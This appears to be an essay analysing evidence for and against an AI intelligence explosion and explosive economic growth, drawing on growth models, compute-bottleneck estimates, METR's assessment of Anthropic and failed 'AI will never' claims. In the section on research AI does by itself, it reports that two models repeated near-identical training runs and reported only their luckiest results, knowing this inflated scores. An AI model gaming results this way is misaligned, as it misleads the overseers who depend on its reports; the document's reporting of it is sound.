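where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate, and if λ is smaller, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

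When people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

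If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then λ/β is 2, and each doubling of A raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. Ten doublings, which make the software a thousand times better, take 40 months, and by month 41 the model predicts infinitely many. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the model must stop applying before then.

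If β is 1.5 instead, λ/β is about 0.67. The second doubling takes 17 months, the third 24 and the fourth 34, and the first ten doublings take 75 years in total. AI does all the research in both cases, so automating research is not enough to produce an explosion.

Past growth rates give some evidence about λ/β. When research inputs grow steadily, software growth settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research inputs, so dividing software growth by research growth gives an estimate of the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates that software efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1. The estimates of software progress they list range from 1.5-fold a year, for one stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for the whole process. With research inputs tripling every year, those figures would put λ/β between 0.4 and 2.1.

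### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the two start out equally important, labour rises tenfold, and computing power stays fixed. Research output then rises about 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, 1.8-fold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is 0. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double output.

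Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, prove that if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ/β exceeds 1. If it is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

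To estimate the elasticity, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. On this reading of the data, the elasticity is 2.58 and an explosion is possible.

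Their other specification assumes that researchers need experiments on nearly the same scale as the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This specification gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

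Adding the size of training runs to the simpler specification reversed its result, which shouldn't have happened if that specification were right. The specification with large experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company's was always one third of its training computing. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Neither estimate is reliable enough to dismiss the bottleneck or rule out an explosion.

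### Capability, efficiency and temporary spurts

The simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of computing power.

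An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks that Tadepalli uses, unlimited computing power could raise research output at most sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, leaving less computing power for each.

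This model has separate λ/β ratios for capability and efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The capability estimate uses tests in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how long a task AI can complete. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random.

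That 49% mostly reflects missing data. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the true chance could be lower even if its inputs are right.

Cunningham and colleagues consider whether AI already helps enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute rises 2.7-fold. If e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, and the historical return to research is 1, a self-sustaining acceleration requires

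1 × 6.5 × e > 1

so each point must add at least 15% to research effort. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its AI model Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, that is an increase of roughly 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness grew, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

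An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Some software improvements may also help only in larger training runs, so they would be of little use without more chips. Or AI might improve quickly at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and slowly at everything else. Better AI also earns money that can buy more chips and data, which can ease these limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to work more slowly than the one in which AI improves software.

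### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, the philosopher who objects to giving bold claims a probability of 1% without new evidence, has also criticised what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that it depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence.

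Thorstad points out that ideas get harder to find. Doubling transistor density every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This shows that β is positive, but the growth condition already allows for that. Over about four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which suggests a λ/β of nearly 5. If the ratio for AI software were similar, automated research would easily meet the condition. Thorstad could fairly reply that chips did not design their successors, and that returns measured in transistors may not carry over to research ability.

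He also objects that performance rises slowly with inputs. In games such as chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern, with each tenfold increase in effective compute adding about 15 points. But the growth condition depends on how much research each extra point makes possible, not on the scale of the index. If every extra point adds 15%, steady gains in points produce exponential gains in research.

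Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks and physical limits will stop the growth. Physical limits show that it must end eventually, but not necessarily soon. Bottlenecks are his best argument, because a single essential step that AI can't speed up would hold back everything else, and nobody has shown that AI research lacks such a step. Together, his objections refute Good's word "unquestionably", but they do not establish that λ/β is below 1.

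### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR tested some of these arguments against evidence from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

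The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

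METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. A change of method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

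Outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers have to take METR's word on the question that matters most for ruling an explosion in or out.

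Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies about a tenfold increase in research labour. Training compute kept growing at its old pace, so software had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important and their elasticity of substitution is 1, labour had to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

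If these estimates are right, they rule out some forms of the compute bottleneck. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could make software improve three times as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the speed-up rules out strong bottleneck views, under which faster growth in labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. But he thinks a bottleneck that appears somewhat later was always more plausible, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. He now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. If progress is only 1.1 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, strong bottlenecks can't be ruled out either.

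The new estimates also affect the comparison with the 15% threshold. If the reported productivity gain went from 4-fold to 12-fold while Anthropic's models gained seven points or fewer, the rough calculation that gave 9% would now give at least 17%. This would not show that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, because staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them and labour is only part of research effort, but the 9% estimate is no longer good evidence against one.

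### Research that AI does by itself

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and asked each to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper on that method.

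By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique, apparently copied from earlier work, made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, although they had written in their working notes that this would inflate their scores. People would have to check such research carefully, which would use up some of the time it saves.

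Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial copy of the published method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

This test rules out the claim that any AI system able to speed up research can already replace the researchers. It involved only one invention, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of research, and it is no evidence about the stronger models companies keep for internal use. The result is also compatible with METR's finding, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time while they still choose the ideas and catch the mistakes.

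Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this middle stage. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this estimate. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. It assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, which Epoch AI's test gives some reason to doubt.

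Tadepalli's formula provides a rough check on the different figures. It implies that a tenfold increase in researchers' output would require AI to be able to do at least 59% of research tasks, even with unlimited computing power. The 26% figure does not contradict this, because AI can do many of the tasks in a project that a person leads. But the answer depends heavily on what people count as automated research.

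### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers train a language model to predict text before they train it to follow instructions or solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the industry's urgent need for shared safety standards justified telling competitors where OpenAI stood.

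The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the slower rate means that the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rises by about 2% a year on average, and the faster rate means a rise of about 17%.

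An explosion would produce a break like this, but so could ordinary events. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and caught up on computing power. If so, the steep part of the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

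Other measures of ability don't show such a sharp break. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another hypothesis from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use extra output when working through a problem. If so, a model could predict text much better than its predecessor without its test scores rising as much. Neither point shows whether AI caused the fall in loss.

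### Which explosions remain possible

Some speeds of explosion can be ruled out on current estimates. The most explosive figures available are software efficiency that was improving tenfold a year, a threefold acceleration of that pace, Tadepalli's upper figure of 2.52 for the efficiency return, λ equal to 1 and no bottlenecks. With these figures, the first doubling takes about five weeks, each later one takes about two thirds as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 15 weeks in total. With software efficiency that was tripling every year, a twofold acceleration and Tadepalli's central figure of 1.07, ten doublings take about two and a half years.

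On these figures, software will not become a thousand times more efficient in a week. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. A further threefold speedup at the start would shorten the 15 weeks only to five. A single discovery far larger than any on record would overturn this conclusion. The figures also don't set an earliest date for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much software would have to improve to reach it. If a tenfold improvement were enough, the same assumptions would allow superintelligence in about 11 weeks without the extra speedup.

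The evidence doesn't rule out an explosion that takes a year or more, or an acceleration that fades after a few doublings. To rule out more, researchers most need to know how fast software efficiency is improving on a fixed set of tasks, and how that rate responds to extra research. Tadepalli calculates that learning the rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. In that model, a reliable figure at the slow end of current estimates would practically rule out a software explosion. To measure the rate, outsiders would need to know how much compute was used to train models released since 2024, which companies mostly keep secret.

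Companies could also measure the compute bottleneck directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power, then comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to give the teams AI labour instead of extra people, and cheapest to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone added almost nothing, even as AI improved, that would be much better evidence against an explosion on fixed hardware than 27 observations from company budgets.

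## Economic growth when some tasks resist automation

Rapid improvement in AI software would not necessarily make the economy grow much faster. Building a house takes plans, permits, concrete, pipes and wiring. If AI drew up the plans instantly and for free, the owner would save an architect's fee, but the house would still take months to build. Economists call the steps that hold up the rest "weak links". Because of them, some economists expect AI to speed up growth only slightly for decades.

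They doubt that explosive growth will happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines this as a year in which the world's output is more than 30% above its highest previous level. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, while one growing at 2% takes 35.

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of work that doesn't become more productive to take up a growing share of costs. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in 1800, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Jones (2025) concludes from this that growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

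Suppose that half of an economy's costs initially go on work whose productivity rises 10% a year, and the other half on work that never improves. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 0.5. (The last section used such an elasticity for computing power and research labour inside an AI company, but here it applies to all the tasks in an economy.) Growth starts at about 5% a year, but falls below 3% after 20 years and below 1% after 50, because a growing share of spending goes on the work that never improves.

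Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that this share fell even as people used far more of it.

### How much free work can add

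Suppose that AI makes some tasks completely free, and that those tasks currently account for a share s of all costs. If σ is below 1 and the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises at most by the factor

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

An economy with two tasks, each using half of the labour, shows where this comes from. Let x and y be the amounts of each task that get done, compared with today. If σ is 0.5, output compared with today is

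Y = 1 / (½ × 1/x + ½ × 1/y)

When the first task becomes free, x can grow without limit, so 1/x shrinks to zero and output doubles. The workers who did that task then move to the second one, which doubles y and doubles output again, for a fourfold gain in total. If σ is close to 0, the two tasks are like left and right shoes, and output equals the smaller of x and y. Free left shoes add nothing until the workers who made them switch to making right shoes, so output only doubles.

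| Share of costs that becomes free | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | about 2,200 |
| 99% | 100 | about 720 | 10,000 | about 4.6 million |

The gain is much smaller if the freed workers can't move to other jobs. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all of it free would raise output by about 2% when σ is 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth, with a σ of 0.3 and everyone else's work unchanged. With the same σ, the formula above allows a rise of up to 78%. The difference depends on whether displaced accountants and programmers can become nurses and electricians, which takes years of training.

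The bound assumes that AI does not help with the remaining tasks. If it also made the people who do them twice as productive, for example by guiding an inexperienced electrician through a repair, the bound would double. The bound also limits the total rise in output but not its speed. A fourfold rise over five years would count as explosive growth, but a hundredfold rise over 50 years would not, since it would average less than 10% a year.

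Nobody knows σ well enough to choose a column of the table with confidence. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts it at 0.3, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. If the tasks that make up 90% of costs became free, a σ of 0.3 would allow a 27-fold rise. A σ of 0.87 would allow a rise of nearly 50 million-fold, though energy and land would run out long before that. These estimates come from economies in which machines could do very little mental work, so they may not hold once machines do most of it.

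### The last few per cent

As s approaches 1, the bound grows without limit. When σ is 0.5, the bound quadruples each time the share of tasks that people still do halves, so going from 90% to 95% automation raises it by the same factor as automating the first half of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI took over 1% of today's tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end. Once no essential task needs people, human labor no longer limits output, although supplies of power and chips still do.

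Anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth permanently therefore has to name an essential task that machines will never do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes human checking of AI's work, and argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% prevents a singularity, meaning infinite growth. That is correct about infinite growth, but if checking is 1% of costs, the table shows that output could still rise between 100-fold and 10,000-fold for σ up to 0.5, which is more than enough for years of explosive growth.

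Physical work is a more common candidate. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room or folding a shirt, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how physical tasks could keep human labour essential. This can happen if computing power is limited and automating these tasks would take a very large amount of it. If computing power can grow without limit, at least one essential physical task has to be impossible to automate with any amount of it. That is hard to believe, because the human body is a physical machine that does all of them.

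People might keep doing some work because customers prefer humans to do it. Chess programs play better than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5–10% of today's tasks. With a σ of about 0.7, they calculate that output could still rise by a factor of roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Laws could also reserve some tasks, such as deciding court cases, for people. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would keep such laws for decades despite the money to be made from automating those tasks. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got both out.

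### Estimates of AI's effect on growth

The best-known low estimate is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* calculates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 14% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.7%. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% could be too high.

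The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the result depends on its two inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a *year*, about ten times as much. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework but used experiments in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. Its estimate was about 20% over a decade, 30 times his figure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% of world output over ten years, alongside AGI scenarios in which the economy grows by 18% or 30% every year. Acemoglu's figure is best read as ruling out a large effect within ten years only if AI's reach and savings stay near those measured on early systems.

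Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth and nine objections to it. Their main argument is that labour is the one major input that people cannot produce by investing more. A company can use its profits to build another factory, but not to create another thousand workers. If AI could do the work, companies could buy more of it, and the extra output would pay for still more AI workers and for research that makes them better. Their simple model assumes no technological progress and a cost of about $15,000 for the hardware and electricity for one AI worker, based on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. World output would then grow by more than 30% a year if people invested about a fifth of it, a common rate in rich countries. The $15,000 does not include a robot body, and the brain could easily do ten times as much computation as they assumed, in which case explosive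 growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each objection unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. One objection is that earlier inventions did not speed up growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a reason to doubt that most new technologies will speed up growth, but note that none of the earlier ones could replace labour in general. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and call any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

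Jones and Tonetti forecast slower growth, based on measurements of past automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that continues, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These numbers are preliminary. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth for 2040 from another version of the fast scenario, and expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much of each industry was automated in the past.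 If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead calibrate their model to recent trends in AI. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change the outcome if automation spreads fast enough. This is consistent with the bound, which holds for a fixed share of automated tasks. They disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how quickly that share will rise, and the history of tractors and spreadsheets is weak evidence about that.

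Recent productivity data don't settle the matter. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the bureau's first estimate of 3.6%, and a revision that large shows that one quarter's figure is weak evidence. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, as one would expect if AI has so far helped mainly with office work. Workers received the lowest share of output on record, which fits growing automation but has other possible causes.

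A growth explosion has clearly not started, but that is weak evidence about whether one will. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks look the same for 75 years.

### What weak links rule out

The argument rules out very large, lasting growth while people still do a substantial share of essential work at close to today's speed. Suppose AI does everything a remote worker can do, which is a third of the economy by cost, and people do the rest as they do now. If σ is 0.5, output can rise at most 2.25-fold. A tenfold rise would need a σ above 0.82, near the top of the published range. Anyone who predicts such a rise from chatbots and coding agents alone has to explain how work on construction sites and in hospitals would speed up.

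The weak-link argument does not exclude explosive growth once nearly all work, including physical work, is automated. Trammell and Korinek find in a review of economic models that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not. Capable, cheap robots would therefore remove much of the limit that weak links place on growth, so progress in robotics is a better warning sign than the growth rate.

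### Danger without fast growth

Low growth is not evidence that AI systems are harmless. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can break the chain. In the two-task economy, if AI makes one task ten times more productive and nobody changes jobs, output rises by only 82%, but if an attacker cuts the amount of that task that gets done to a tenth, output falls by 82%. Jones's examples are a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, neither of which requires AI that can care for patients or wire a house.

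Growth statistics also average over everything people buy, while a dangerous ability can exist in one company's data centre before anyone sells it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that total output could stay low because people insist on human teachers and therapists, even as military strength, energy use and chip production grow explosively. A government that waited for AI to show up in national income before preparing for its dangers could wait too long, even if predictions of slow growth are right.

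## Claims that AI would never do something

A single success can disprove a claim that AI will never do a particular thing, and several such claims failed in 2026. People often remember these claims as broader than they were, so it matters who made them, when, and in what words.

The classic case is the claim that computers would never play good chess, which Deep Blue refuted by beating Kasparov. People often attribute this claim to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, but he didn't make it. In 1958 two leading AI researchers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus answered in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that no chess program could yet play even at an amateur level. Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him, and people have since told the story as if he had said computers would never play well.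 Dreyfus replied that he had only reported what the programs of the day could do.

### Reasoning and walls

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning, which adjusts a large neural network to fit examples, is the method behind all of today's leading AI models. Marcus argued that it would stay unreliable until developers combined it with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. His argument applied only to neural networks working alone, though the title sounds like a claim about all AI.

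Two papers from 2024 also made narrower claims than people tend to remember. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al.) argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", and recommended pairing them with programs that check their output. When *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al.) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and added irrelevant remarks, the models' scores fell, sometimes steeply. The paper hypothesized that "current LLMs cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy steps from their training data.

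Later models have done far harder mathematics. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When its hardest tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

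That result contradicts the view that Mirzadeh and colleagues had found a permanent limit, but not their finding itself, which described the models of 2024. A defender of the permanent limit could say that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning isn't "genuine" either. If "genuine" reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems in many steps, the defender is wrong. If it excludes whatever a language model does, no test could count against the claim, and the claim has no bearing on what AI will be able to do.

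Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry, made broader claims. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Dan Luu is openly hostile to Zitron but gives the dates and wording of his claims in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu also reports Zitron's 2024 argument that models' rate of false statements could not fall further, which would have capped their performance at that year's level. The rise in FrontierMath scores shows that performance was not capped.

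A weaker form of the claim is more plausible. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell only slowly until early 2026, so one way of improving models may well have been close to its limit. But people who predicted that progress would stop altogether were wrong to generalize from that one method, because developers made large gains in the same period by training models to work through problems in steps.

Marcus also said that language models would never be able to deliver what companies had promised for AI agents, according to Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* (2026). The exact wording of this claim is uncertain because Newport paraphrases it, quoting only Marcus's remark that developers were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made one of the promises when he said that agents might "materially change the output of companies"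 in 2025. Newport accepted that agents were already good at programming, but complained that nothing comparable had arrived for other work. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's own research since then has materially changed one company's output, but we can infer little from that about agents that fill in paperwork or book hotel rooms.

### New mathematics

The claim that computers cannot discover mathematics goes back to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, "has no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She was describing only that machine. The modern version compares language models to parrots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from its training data "without any reference to meaning".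 It is easy to infer from this description that such a system can only rearrange what people have already written, though the paper made no prediction about mathematics.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that already existed, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. Before a result can count against a claim that AI will "never" do something, somebody has to check that it is both correct and new. A genuine counterexample to such a claim came in May 2026, when an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes.

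On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One of the remaining manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that finding even a near-optimal answer to many optimisation problems is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Such an invention is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only rearrange familiar material.

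Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published the proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

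The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the actual count is 78,498, an error of about 130. The hypothesis says that as the upper limit increases, this error never grows much faster than the limit's square root, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million.

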